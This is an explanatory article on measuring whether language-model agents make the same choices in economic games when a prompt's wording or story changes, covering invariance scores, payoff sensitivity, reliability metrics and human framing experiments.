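The share of B choices changed considerably more for Mistral than for Claude, but only because more than a quarter of the Claude family's answers contained no valid choice. All of Claude's valid answers also switched from A to B. An invariance score based on valid answers alone would be 0 for Claude. Counting invalid answers as a third action would raise it to 0.27, since the share of those answers barely changed. Two testers with the same data could therefore disagree about whether Mistral and Claude are equally sensitive, unless they first agree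 on how to count invalid answers.

DeepSeek's change was not statistically significant, and Wang and Zhang call it the least sensitive family. That conclusion rests on only three models, and pooling their answers could hide shifts in opposite directions. The significance tests for the other families treat each answer as independent, although at such a low temperature a model's 20 answers are probably nearly identical. The overall effect is clearly large, but the ranking of families is much less certain. Each frame had only one wording, so the results can't show how much of the effect depends on the exact wording.

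The two prompts are close to payoff-equivalent. The second does not say what happens if exactly half choose B, which hardly matters in a vote by all of humanity. More importantly, it leaves the reader to work out that choosing A is always safe. Some models may have chosen B because they missed this. Under the second prompt, models chose B in 25% of answers with visible reasoning, compared with 81% of answers without it. This is consistent with that explanation, but the two groups of answers may have come from different models. Wang and Zhang also suggested that isolation makes framing effects stronger. They did not test models that could communicate, so the experiment can't show whether this is true.

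### Tests of current models

No published framing test seems to cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. The most capable models in *GT-HarmBench* are Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and only the first two were tested on the bare tables. Montero-Porras and colleagues tested how GPT-5.4 responds to the wording of defaults. Han and colleagues' experiment with payoff units used smaller models from 2026, such as GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Wang and Zhang list only model families, so their results can't be matched to particular versions.

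In these results, more capable models were not reliably more invariant. Claude Opus 4.5 changed more than any other model between stories and bare tables in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were among the models least affected by the order of options. Newer models may well have fewer arbitrary biases and still respond strongly to a story, so testers shouldn't assume that reducing one effect also reduces the other.

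Testing only with bare payoff tables would probably make current models look more invariant than they are. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. All eight of the newer ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 mini, defected essentially every time, while GPT-4o mixed the two actions. Models that always defect in a bare table will also defect in most variants of it, so their invariance scores will be close to 1.

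Kundu and colleagues then told the models how similar their co-player was to them, from 0% to 100%. Six of the eight newer models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. This information may give a model a good reason to cooperate, because a very similar co-player is likely to make the same choice. A frame that describes the co-player as "another copy of you" therefore can't be treated as equivalent to one about a stranger. But some models cooperated significantly less when the prompt stated how different the players were rather than how similar. That looks more like an ordinary framing effect, since "90% similar" should mean the same as "10% different".

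Kundu and colleagues collected only 10 answers for each decision. A model that cooperates 26% of the time would give no cooperative answers in a set of 10 about 5% of the time. Their results are strong evidence of large shifts, such as those from 0% to 100%, but calculating a precise invariance score would require many more trials.

### A format for reporting scores

A useful report gives one row for each model, game and pair of frames. Each row should include the direction of the change, an uncertainty interval and the noise floor. Direction matters because an agent that becomes too trusting under a friendship frame poses a different risk from one that becomes too hostile under a business frame. A note should state the distance measure, the number of trials and wordings, the decoding settings, and how the tester counted invalid answers.

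The example below applies the Jensen-Shannon formula, without the 30% reduction used by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, to the counts they recovered for the business and friends frames. Each frame had one wording and 300 trials at a temperature of 0.8, and the recovered counts do not include invalid answers. The intervals are approximate and apply only to new trials of the same prompts. GPT-4 has no interval in Prisoner's Delight because all 600 of its choices were the same.

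| Model | Game | Invariance score | 95% interval | Change in cooperation, business to friends | Noise floor (average divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.93 | 0.90 to 0.97 | +24 points | 0.001 |
| GPT-3.5 | Snowdrift | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.98 | +21 points | 0.001 |
| GPT-3.5 | Stag Hunt | 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.99 | +17 points | 0.001 |
| GPT-3.5 | Prisoner's Delight | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.98 | +24 points | 0.001 |
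| GPT-4 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.09 | +99 points | 0.001 |
| GPT-4 | Snowdrift | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.08 | +99 points | 0.001 |
| GPT-4 | Stag Hunt | 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.94 | +18 points | 0.001 |
| GPT-4 | Prisoner's Delight | 1.00 | none | 0 points | 0.000 |

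## Deciding when a change of behaviour is a fault

A tester needs a standard of good choice to call a change in an agent's choices a fault. The usual standard is description invariance, which requires a rational agent to evaluate the same options the same way regardless of their description.

The best-known violation comes from Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease that will probably kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a 1/3 chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. A second version describes the same programmes by the number of people who will die. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a slightly modified version, in which 71% of people chose the certain option when it was described in lives saved, but only 55% did when it was described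 in deaths. If one programme is better, anyone who switches between versions has chosen the worse one at least once.

### A proof that a good agent is invariant

Dong and colleagues' theorem makes the same argument for AI agents. Let U(F, x) be the average value of an action distribution F to the evaluator, where x is again the payoff-relevant part of the environment. The agent is aligned if, in every environment, its action distribution has the highest possible value to the evaluator. The proof in Dong and colleagues then runs as follows:

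1. Take two frames with the same x but different wording, z₁ and z₂.
2. Because the agent is aligned, its distributions under both frames maximise U(F, x).
3. By assumption, only one distribution, B(x), does so.
4. The agent's distribution is therefore B(x) under both frames.

So if an agent's distributions differ between the two frames, at least one distribution is worse for the evaluator than it could have been.

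The theorem requires more than a high invariance score. If the agent can choose any distribution over actions, a unique best distribution must put all its probability on a single action. A mixture of cooperating and defecting could be best only if both actions had the same value, and then every other mixture would be equally good. A model that cooperates half the time under every frame therefore can't be aligned in the theorem's sense, even though it scores 1 for invariance.

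The Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies the assumptions if the user wants only the agent's own points. If the co-player cooperates with probability q, defecting earns 1 + 4q points more than cooperating. GPT-4 cooperated in 98.7% of the friends trials, so such a user would lose between about 1 point per game if the friend always defects and 5 if the friend always cooperates.

### When there is no single best action

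The uniqueness assumption fails even in the disease problem for someone who cares only about the average number of lives saved, because both programmes save 200 people on average. They can choose differently in the two versions without doing worse in either.

Exact ties are rare, but near-ties can also make a large change almost harmless. Suppose the co-player in Snowdrift cooperates with probability 0.2, so that defecting earns 3.6 points on average and cooperating earns 3.4. An agent that always defects under one frame and always cooperates under another has an invariance score of 0, yet it loses only 0.2 points per game when it cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperator, an agent that never cooperates under one frame and cooperates 10% of the time under another scores 0.95 but loses 0.5 points. Dong and colleagues call this loss regret, defined as the value of the best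 distribution minus the value of the agent's own distribution. A tester who can estimate what the co-player will do should report regret beside the invariance score.

Games with several equilibria cause a different problem, because the payoff table alone doesn't determine a best action. In the Stag Hunt, two copies of an agent might reach the cooperative equilibrium under one frame and the other equilibrium under another. A user would much prefer the first, which gives each player 10 points instead of 3, but the theorem applies only once x also includes how likely the co-player is to cooperate.

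Incomplete preferences are probably a more common exception than ties. McKenzie and colleagues point out that rationality doesn't require a person to rank every pair of options. Suppose a manager thinks one point of delivery reliability is worth somewhere between two and three points of price. The manager prefers an offer that scores 5 on reliability and 5 on price to one that scores 4 and 6, but has no settled view on whether the first offer beats one that scores 4 and 7.5. Raising the 7.5 to 7.6 doesn't settle the matter, whereas any improvement would break a true tie. A purchasing agent that picks the 5-and-5 offer under one frame and the 4-and-7.5 offer under another, such as a friendly frame and a formal one, hasn't acted against the manager's preferences.

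A series of such choices can still do harm. The agent might give up the offer that scores 4 and 7.5 for the one that scores 5 and 5, then give that up for one that scores 4 and 7.4. Each exchange is defensible, but together they leave the manager with a worse price and the same reliability. A supplier who controls the wording could cause this deliberately. An agent with incomplete instructions therefore needs to take account of its earlier choices, even if it doesn't need to treat every frame alike.

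The user may also want more than the stated points, such as loyalty to an old partner. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people who show framing effects wish they didn't, but the survey evidence is mixed. In two experiments by Frisch that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 69% and 47% of people who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently agreed afterwards that both should be treated the same. In McKenzie and colleagues' own experiment, 45% of participants rated ground beef differently when it was labelled "85% lean" than when it was labelled "15% fat". Only 15% of all participants changed a rating after seeing the descriptions side by side, and hearing arguments for and against invariance made little difference. A tester should therefore show the user both prompts and both choices and ask whether the difference is acceptable, instead of assuming that the user wants invariance.

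### When a frame is evidence about the co-player

Even a user who cares only about points may want the agent to respond to a frame. In the Stag Hunt from the first table, cooperating is better if the co-player cooperates with probability above 1/6. Suppose strangers in business cooperate 10% of the time and friends 90%. Against a stranger, cooperating earns 2.8 points on average and defecting 3.2. Against a friend, cooperating earns 9.2 and defecting 4.8. An agent that switches from defecting to cooperating when it reads "friend" makes the higher-scoring choice both times, although its invariance score is 0.

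This defence holds only if the word "friend" raises the probability that the co-player cooperates from below 1/6 to above it. If strangers cooperate 40% of the time, cooperating is already better in the business framing, with an expected 5.2 points against 3.8 for defecting, so learning that the co-player is a friend should not change the agent's choice.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, beliefs about an independent co-player can't justify any change of behaviour, because defecting earns more whatever the co-player does. The table extends the earlier check on whether trust explains GPT-4's choices in Snowdrift to all four games. It compares how trust should affect the choices of an agent that wants only points with the changes, in percentage points, that Lorè and Heydari's charts show between the business and friends frames.

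| Game | Effect of more trust on cooperation | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | None | +24 | +99 | +88 |
| Snowdrift | None or a fall | +21 | +99 | +79 |
| Stag Hunt | None or a rise | +17 | +18 | +43 |
| Prisoner's Delight | None | +24 | 0 | +14 |

Only the Stag Hunt results, and GPT-4's in Prisoner's Delight, fit the trust explanation. The friends prompt also changed the goal, but a simple concern for the friend's points doesn't explain GPT-4's behaviour either. A player who values both sides' points equally should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift only if the co-player cooperates with probability below 3/4. Above that, defecting gives a higher expected total. If GPT-4 expected its friend to cooperate, its near-constant cooperation looks more like loyalty, or a rule about how to treat friends, than an attempt to maximise the total.

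The rule about the Prisoner's Dilemma has one disputed exception. If two players reason alike, a player's own choice is evidence about what the other will do. Suppose they make the same choice with probability s. The player's expected payoff is then 5s + 2(1 − s) given that it cooperates, and 3s + 10(1 − s) given that it defects. Under evidential decision theory, the player should maximise this expected payoff, so it should cooperate when s is above 0.8. Under causal decision theory, it should defect whatever the value of s, because its choice doesn't cause the co-player's.

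Models differ on whether a co-player's similarity should affect their choice. Kundu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini defected even when told that its co-player was 100% similar, and in its reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker. Other models treated similarity as the chance of a matching choice and calculated an expected payoff. Both policies are defensible. Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour is harder to defend, because its cooperation peaked at 70% when similarity was 80% and fell to zero as similarity rose further. Three other models cooperated even when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, so they seem to have reacted partly to the mention of similarity.

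### Labels that help players coordinate

In some games an agent that ignores labels will do badly. In Schelling's example, two people must meet in New York without agreeing on a place beforehand. Grand Central Station is a focal point, meaning a choice that stands out to both. If they ignored every name and description, they would have to choose at random, and with ten equally good meeting places they would meet one time in ten. The fixed order of options in *GT-HarmBench*'s coordination games was a similar cue for coordination.

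The name of a whole game can also be a focal point. In *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Strategic Choice*, Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2006) give two versions of a Stag Hunt that differ only in name, "let's get 7" and "let's get 9". The players earn 9 each if both choose *a*, and 7 each if both choose *b*. If they choose differently, the one who chose *a* gets 0 and the other gets 8. Choosing *a* is better only if the co-player chooses it with probability above 7/8, so a player needs a strong reason to expect it, which a name that both players can see might provide.

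This argument holds only if the co-player sees the same label and is likely to respond to it. If a purchasing agent's private instructions call a negotiation "the partnership game", the agent has no reason to expect a supplier to act on that name.

### What a choice of words reveals

Two descriptions can be logically equivalent and still give a listener different information. Sher and McKenzie point out that speakers don't choose their words at random. People are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener who hears the phrase has some evidence that the cup used to be full. In one earlier study, people gave a research team a larger budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie instead described either an impressive or an unimpressive team and asked people to report its record to a manager.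 People were more likely to mention successes if the team was impressive. A manager who gives more money after hearing about successes is therefore responding to evidence about the team's quality.

McKenzie and colleagues conclude that invariance is required only for frames that are information-equivalent, meaning that they give the same information relevant to the choice. But they would excuse a framing effect only if someone showed both that speakers choose the frame under certain conditions and that those conditions justify the listener's response. They don't think anyone has shown this for the disease problem.

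An invariance test assigns frames at random, so the frame in a test gives no evidence about the co-player. The agent doesn't have this information, and may be applying a rule that works well in ordinary use. McKenzie and colleagues borrow a distinction between errors, which break a norm in an artificial experiment, and mistakes, which have consequences in real life. A frame effect in a test is by itself evidence only of an error.

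For a deployed agent, however, the co-player often chooses the words. Suppose 10% of suppliers intend to cooperate in a Stag Hunt. If 80% of them talk about friendship and only 20% of the others do, hearing such talk raises the probability that a supplier will cooperate from 10% to about 31%, and the agent should cooperate. If 80% of the others have also learned to talk about friendship, the probability stays at 10% and the agent should defect. Suppliers who plan to defect have a reason to learn this, because they earn 5 points if the agent cooperates and 3 if it doesn't. A cue that was reliable in the human conversations a model learned from may therefore stop being reliable once suppliers know that an agent responds to it.

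### Experiments with people

Psychologists and economists have spent two decades studying whether social labels change what people want or what they expect. *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) reports two experiments, one with American college students and one with Israeli pilots and their instructors. All of them played a Prisoner's Dilemma called either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game" over several rounds. Players cooperated significantly less under the Wall Street name, and the name affected their choices far more than people predicting those choices had expected. The players' reputations didn't help to predict who would cooperate.

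Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, tried to separate desires from expectations. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, people were again more likely to cooperate in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game". The difference vanished when only one player controlled her own action or when the players moved one after the other. If the word "community" had made people want to cooperate, it should have raised cooperation in those versions too.

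The rule that beliefs can't matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma covers only players who want nothing except points, so this result doesn't contradict it. Suppose exploiting a cooperator makes a player feel as bad as losing 6 points would. Defecting against a cooperator earns 10 points but is then worth only 4 to that player. Cooperating becomes the better choice if the co-player cooperates with probability above 1/2, so for this player the game works like a Stag Hunt. The label can then change the player's choice by changing what the player expects the co-player to do, without changing the player's values.

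Dufwenberg and colleagues measured expectations directly. They had 255 people in Bonn play a one-round public goods game in groups of three. Each player had 20 tokens, and each token in the common pool paid half a token to every member of the group, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. The instructions called the session either "the experiment" or "the community experiment", and described the choice as either giving to the pool or taking from it. After choosing, players guessed what the other two had contributed and what those two had guessed. They earned €20 for each exactly correct guess.

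The frames changed expectations more clearly than contributions. On average, players expected others to contribute about 8 tokens each under the neutral "give" frame, but only slightly more than 4 under the community "take" frame. The community label lowered contributions, the opposite of what Liberman, Samuels and Ross found. Dufwenberg and colleagues could only suggest that the word "community" means different things to different groups.

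They also show how a frame could matter when there is no uncertainty about anyone's actions. A player who dislikes letting others down may give more simply because the recipient expects more. In their public goods game, contributing a token costs the player half a token. If each token short of what others expect causes guilt worth more than half a token, the player does best to contribute exactly what others expect. Contributions rose with what players thought others expected under all four combinations of frames, leaving out players who gave nothing despite thinking that others expected something. But players reported their expectations after choosing, so some may have reported whatever made their choice look reasonable.

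Later experiments mostly support the view that beliefs matter, but not that any label has a fixed effect. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found higher contributions to a repeated game under the Wall Street name than under the Community name, but the difference disappeared after controlling for players' beliefs. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold et al., 2023) measured people's concern for others and their beliefs about others' cooperation. Both predicted contributions, but the frames themselves had mixed effects.

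Masiliūnas and Nax (2020), in *Framing and repeated competition*, used a comparison much like the one between the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift. Presenting the game through an economic story instead of an abstract description made people more competitive when the best response to a more competitive opponent was to compete harder, but not when it was to back off. This is expected if the story mainly changes players' beliefs. The effect also shrank as players updated those beliefs.

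For an AI agent, the reversals in framing effects matter as much as the role of beliefs. If "community" raises cooperation in one group and lowers it in another, an agent can't infer the probability of cooperation from the word alone. It needs evidence about the people or agents it is dealing with.

Some changes of presentation give no hint about the co-player. *How Framing Influences Strategic Interactions* (Hsee, Imas and Li, 2025) compares listing the outcome of every combination of actions with describing how the relationship between the players' actions determines the outcome. If an agent chose differently under these two descriptions, the change would be hard to justify by trust in the co-player, and a misreading would be the more likely cause.

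### Whether invariance binds agents with limited knowledge

Philosophers disagree about whether examples like these call for a more careful principle or show that invariance is sometimes the wrong standard. In *Description invariance*, Fisher (2023) prefers a more careful principle. It requires an agent to evaluate a thing the same way under different descriptions, unless the agent does not know that the descriptions refer to the same thing or does not know that the surrounding context is the same. Each exception applies only if the possible difference would justify a different evaluation.

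Two of Fisher's examples show why that last condition matters. A student who doesn't know that Cicero and Tully were the same man, and who has read different speeches under each name, can reasonably rate Cicero's speeches above Tully's. A customer who tries on a yellow dress and then learns that Givenchy made it can't reasonably say that it now fits better. The customer didn't know who made the dress, but the maker's name has no bearing on the fit.

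The same condition applies to most frame effects in games: a change of behaviour is a fault unless the frame could justify it. In the Stag Hunt, a model that sees only the friends prompt doesn't know that its co-player is as likely to cooperate as the one in the business prompt, and a difference in that likelihood would justify a different choice. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, no such difference could justify cooperating more when the action is labelled N instead of I.

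Fisher's exception for ignorance might clear a model of irrationality if it didn't work out which option was always safe in Wang and Zhang's vote, but a user would still want a model that could. Ignorance is also a weak excuse for models that identify the game correctly. Robinson and Burden found that decisions varied across stories just as much when a model had said that the story was a Prisoner's Dilemma, although some of their stories didn't fit that game.

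Bermúdez goes further and argues that the invariance requirement does not apply to some choices. McKenzie and colleagues explain that, on this view, a person with conflicting values may need to look at a problem from several perspectives, and different frames bring different values to mind. Their example is Sartre's student, who must choose between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to look after his mother. If the conflict is unresolved, a choice that depends on the frame may reflect a useful ability to see both sides.

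Fisher sees little reason to weaken the principle until someone has shown that people regularly violate the refined version. Many apparent violations may be reasonable responses to different information. It is also hard to excuse an AI agent with Bermúdez's argument, because seeing both sides requires considering both frames, and a model in an invariance test usually sees only one. A model that chooses loyalty when the prompt mentions friends, and profit when it mentions business, may never have weighed one against the other. When an agent acts on someone's behalf, the conflict is also the user's, and the agent can ask which value should come first.

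### A test that separates beliefs from other causes

A tester can check whether beliefs about the co-player explain a frame effect by telling the agent the co-player's move. One set of trials adds a sentence such as "the other player has already chosen A" to every frame, and a second set uses "has already chosen B" instead. The tester compares frames only within each set, because revealing a move changes the problem in the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift. An effect that came from beliefs about the move should disappear. The added sentence also removes the argument for cooperating with a similar player, because the agent's choice is no longer evidence about the other player's.

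Suppose an agent in the Stag Hunt cooperates in 20% of business trials and 95% of friends trials. The tester then states in both prompts that the co-player is a program that cooperates in nine games out of ten. If the rates become 93% and 96%, beliefs about the co-player probably accounted for nearly all of the original gap. If they stay near 20% and 95%, the story is affecting the choice in some other way.

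*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) shows how revealing one player's move to the other can rule out trust as an explanation for cooperation. In Prisoner's Dilemmas where one player moves first, GPT-4o often cooperated as the second mover even after the first mover had defected, so it can't have been expecting the other player to cooperate. The same set-up would work for comparing a business version of the game with a friends version, though the experiment didn't compare frames.

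Even when an agent knows its co-player's move, the story may suggest other considerations. The agent may still cooperate with a friend with future dealings in mind, a reason GPT-4 gave in the explanation that Lorè and Heydari examined. Using a program as the co-player in every frame makes that reason less plausible, but the story about friends is then harder to keep.

Asking the agent how likely the co-player is to cooperate is easier but less dependable, because the question can change the agent's choice. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prompting method that has a model predict the other player's move before making its own, to connect its predictions with its actions. The tester should therefore ask for beliefs and choices in separate conversations.

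An agent's stated beliefs may also be a poor guide to what drives its choice. Sobotka and colleagues compared what models said about hidden features of a game with estimates read from their internal activity. The internal estimates were more accurate in four of five tasks, and models often failed to choose the best response to either the stated or the internal estimates. If an agent says that friends and strangers are equally likely to cooperate but treats them differently, the tester can't be sure that beliefs played no part, so fixing the other player's move gives stronger evidence than asking.

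The results support different verdicts depending on what the user wants:

| Result | Probable cause | Is it a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The effect disappears once the agent knows the co-player's move | Beliefs about the co-player | Only if the beliefs are unwarranted |
| The effect remains in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the user wants only points | A changed goal or a habit tied to the story | Yes |
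| The effect remains, and the user also values the relationship | An aim that the points leave out | Not if the agent weighs it as the user would |
| Letters or layout change the choice | A bias in reading or answering | Yes, unless both players can use them to coordinate |

An agent's beliefs need to be checked separately from its choices. If an agent expects 90% of self-described friends to cooperate, a firm can compare that prediction with its own records. If suppliers who open with talk of friendship keep their promises no more often than other suppliers, the agent is too trusting, even if its choice is the best response to its beliefs.

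## Checking whether the score measures reliability

An agent that trusts suppliers too much can still get a high invariance score if it trusts them equally under every frame. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence from those conditions. An invariance score provides evidence about a few frames but no definition of failure.

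A firm could define a failure of its purchasing agent as any choice that earns at least half a point less, on average, than the best available action. It could then list the messages and payoffs the agent is likely to face and draw test games from them. If the agent played 149 independent games without a failure, the firm could be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 2% under those conditions.

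Pan and colleagues add that such evidence may no longer hold once the model, prompt or tools change. Cooperation, for example, can differ greatly between model versions. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games, most of them over several rounds. In games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperation rate fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash.

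### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four dimensions, which they took from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They measure these with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metrics | Question for the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? |
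| Robustness | Tool faults, changes in the environment, reworded prompts | Does it still succeed when conditions change? |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Does its stated confidence match its success? |
| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of harm | How often does it break a rule, and how badly? |

Their overall score averages the first three dimensions. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. They leave out adversarial attacks, so their results don't cover a supplier who searches for the wording that wins a concession.

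Prompt robustness is the metric closest to an invariance score. It divides the success rate on reworded tasks by the success rate on the original tasks, and caps the result at 1:

prompt robustness = min(success rate when reworded / original success rate, 1).

This ratio requires a correct answer for each task, while an invariance score requires only the agent's choices. A tester can therefore compute an invariance score for the Stag Hunt without knowing what the co-player will do, but the score won't show whether changing the frame made the agent's choices better or worse.

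In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a tester can compute both measures if the user wants the agent to maximize only its own points, because defecting is then correct. GPT-4 defected in every business trial and in 1.3% of the friends trials. Its prompt robustness is 0.013 if the business frame is the original, but 1 (the cap) if the friends frame is. The invariance score is 0.05 either way. A tester who uses prompt robustness should therefore fix the original frame in advance or report both directions.

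The ratio can also hide changes that cancel out. An agent that completes 60 of 100 tasks in their original wording and 60 after rewording gets a perfect 1, although the result could have changed on as many as 80 of the tasks. Sampling noise, by contrast, can make an agent look less robust than it is. Chance will sometimes push the ratio below 1, but the cap prevents it from going above 1. With 130 independent trials of each wording, an agent whose true success rate is 60% under both would average about 0.96 instead of 1.

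Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task. Prompt robustness varied widely across models, and the newest models generally showed only modest improvement. Yet most models performed well when tools failed or data formats changed.

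Most leading models lost little accuracy when the customer-service tasks were reworded, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tools allow only a few sensible sequences of actions, which limits the damage from a misreading. On GAIA, an agent that misreads a question slightly may start a different web search and make the error worse at each step. An open-ended negotiation is probably closer to GAIA in this respect.

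To measure outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times. If an agent succeeds with probability p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The estimate needs many runs. With the five they used, an agent that succeeds half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, even though they set the temperature to 0 where a model allowed it, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better.

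### Stable agents that play badly

Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. Simple games show how much these properties can differ. The table below applies the consistency formula to cooperation instead of success and averages the result over the business and friends frames. The last column assumes a co-player that cooperates half the time.

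| Agent | Invariance score in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Consistency in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Average points in Prisoner's Delight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the dominant action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.5 |
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.5 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 6.5 |

A test on the Prisoner's Dilemma alone can't distinguish the agent that always defects from one that works out which action is dominant.

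A firm that controls the wording of every prompt might reasonably prefer GPT-4 to the coin, because it could predict nearly all of GPT-4's moves. But if suppliers write part of the prompt, the firm should worry about GPT-4.

GPT-3.5 has the highest average invariance score of the three models Lorè and Heydari tested. But it mostly defects in Prisoner's Delight, and under either frame it would earn more there by tossing a coin to choose its moves.

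GPT-5 Nano, a newer model, almost always defected in Affonso's repeated games. It cooperated 2.1% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 1.0% after its opponent had defected. Affonso did not run the planned tests of different stories at scale, so the model's invariance across frames is unknown. But if it defects this often under every frame, its invariance score will be close to 1.

Affonso's data also show the problem with rewarding an agent for behaving the same way when something relevant changes. An opponent's last move is useful information in a repeated game, so the two possible moves aren't equivalent frames. If a tester treated them as equivalent anyway, GPT-5 Nano would score above 0.99. Llama 3.3 70B would also score 0.99, although it cooperated more after a defection (22%) than after cooperation (14%), which rewards the opponent for defecting. Claude Opus 4.6 would score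 only 0.32 because it cooperated 93% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection, which is a sensible way to work with a cooperative partner while protecting itself.

### Adding payoff sensitivity

One remedy is to report payoff sensitivity beside the invariance score, since a good agent should change its choices when the payoffs give it a reason to. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose measuring this sensitivity with a parameter λ, the log-odds of cooperating divided by g, where g is the average payoff advantage of cooperating as a share of the game's payoff range.

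In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the co-player cooperates half the time, cooperating earns 3.5 points on average and defecting earns 6.5. The payoffs range from 2 to 10, so g is the difference of −3 divided by 8, or −0.375. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 26 of 300 trials under the business frame. The formula adds half a trial to each action so that a count of 0 doesn't give an infinite result, which makes the cooperation rate 26.5/301, or 0.088. The log-odds of cooperating are log(0.088/0.912), or −2.34, and dividing by −0.375 gives a λ of about 6.2. Under the friends frame, the log-odds are −0.74 and λ is about 2.0.

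A general habit of defecting explains these figures and the results in Prisoner's Delight better than attention to the payoffs does. The figures alone suggest that GPT-3.5 paid attention to the payoffs, especially in business. But in Prisoner's Delight it mostly defected, even though cooperating earns 6.5 on average and defecting 3.5, which makes g +0.375. The raw values of λ are therefore −3.8 in business and −0.7 with friends, and the formula raises both to its minimum of 0.

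The problem is that the formula has no term for a habit. A tester can add one, b, by fitting both games together:

log-odds of cooperating = b + λg.

A negative b represents a lean towards defection that does not depend on the payoffs. With one observation from each game, λ is the difference between the two log-odds divided by 0.75, and b is their average. Using the same counts gives these values:

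| Agent | λ, business | b, business | λ, friends | b, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0 | −6.4 | 0 | −6.4 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.2 | −1.9 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 17.1 | 0 | 2.9 | 5.3 |

The agent that always defects and the one that tosses a coin both have a payoff sensitivity of 0, and GPT-3.5's is very low. In the business frame, GPT-4 follows the payoffs almost perfectly. In the friends frame, it favours cooperation so strongly that the payoffs hardly affect its choices, and the estimate of 2.9 depends on only four defections in 600 trials. These results show that the friends frame replaced a sensible response to payoffs with a strong tendency to cooperate, which the low invariance score alone does not reveal.

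The size of a large λ means little because it depends on the number of trials. An agent that never cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets a λ of about 11 from 30 trials and 17 from 300. With 3,000 trials, it reaches 20, the highest value the formula allows. The tester should therefore use the same number of trials for every agent and treat all values near the top as "high".

The estimate also depends on what the agent expects from the co-player. GPT-3.5's λ of 6.2 in the business Prisoner's Dilemma would be 18.7 if it were certain the co-player would defect, and 3.7 if it were certain the co-player would cooperate. But greater trust in friends can't explain the lower λ in the friends frame. An agent gains more by defecting against a cooperator, so correcting for that trust would make λ even lower.

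### Changing payoffs and labels separately

Another way to test whether an agent follows the payoffs is to change a familiar game. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) starts with a 16-round Prisoner's Dilemma. One variant keeps its payoffs but renames the actions "stag" and "hare", as in the Stag Hunt. Another uses the payoffs of the Stag Hunt, which remove the advantage of defecting against a cooperator. An agent that understands the game should ignore the first change and respond to the second.

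The stronger models stayed mostly stable when only the labels changed, but Mistral Large became more erratic and slower to adapt to its opponents. Changing the payoffs exposed more failures. Many models moved towards the outcome that is best for both players, though some took several rounds. DeepSeek R1 and the Claude Sonnet 4 variants often stayed with the safer action and missed the higher payoff.

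These results are only a partial test of payoff sensitivity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B already cooperated in every round of the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma when they played copies of themselves. If such a model also cooperates fully under the Stag Hunt payoffs, it may have responded to the new incentives or kept cooperating regardless of them. Most pairings also had only five games. A one-round comparison of the Prisoner's Dilemma with Prisoner's Delight would be a clearer test, because the dominant action reverses.

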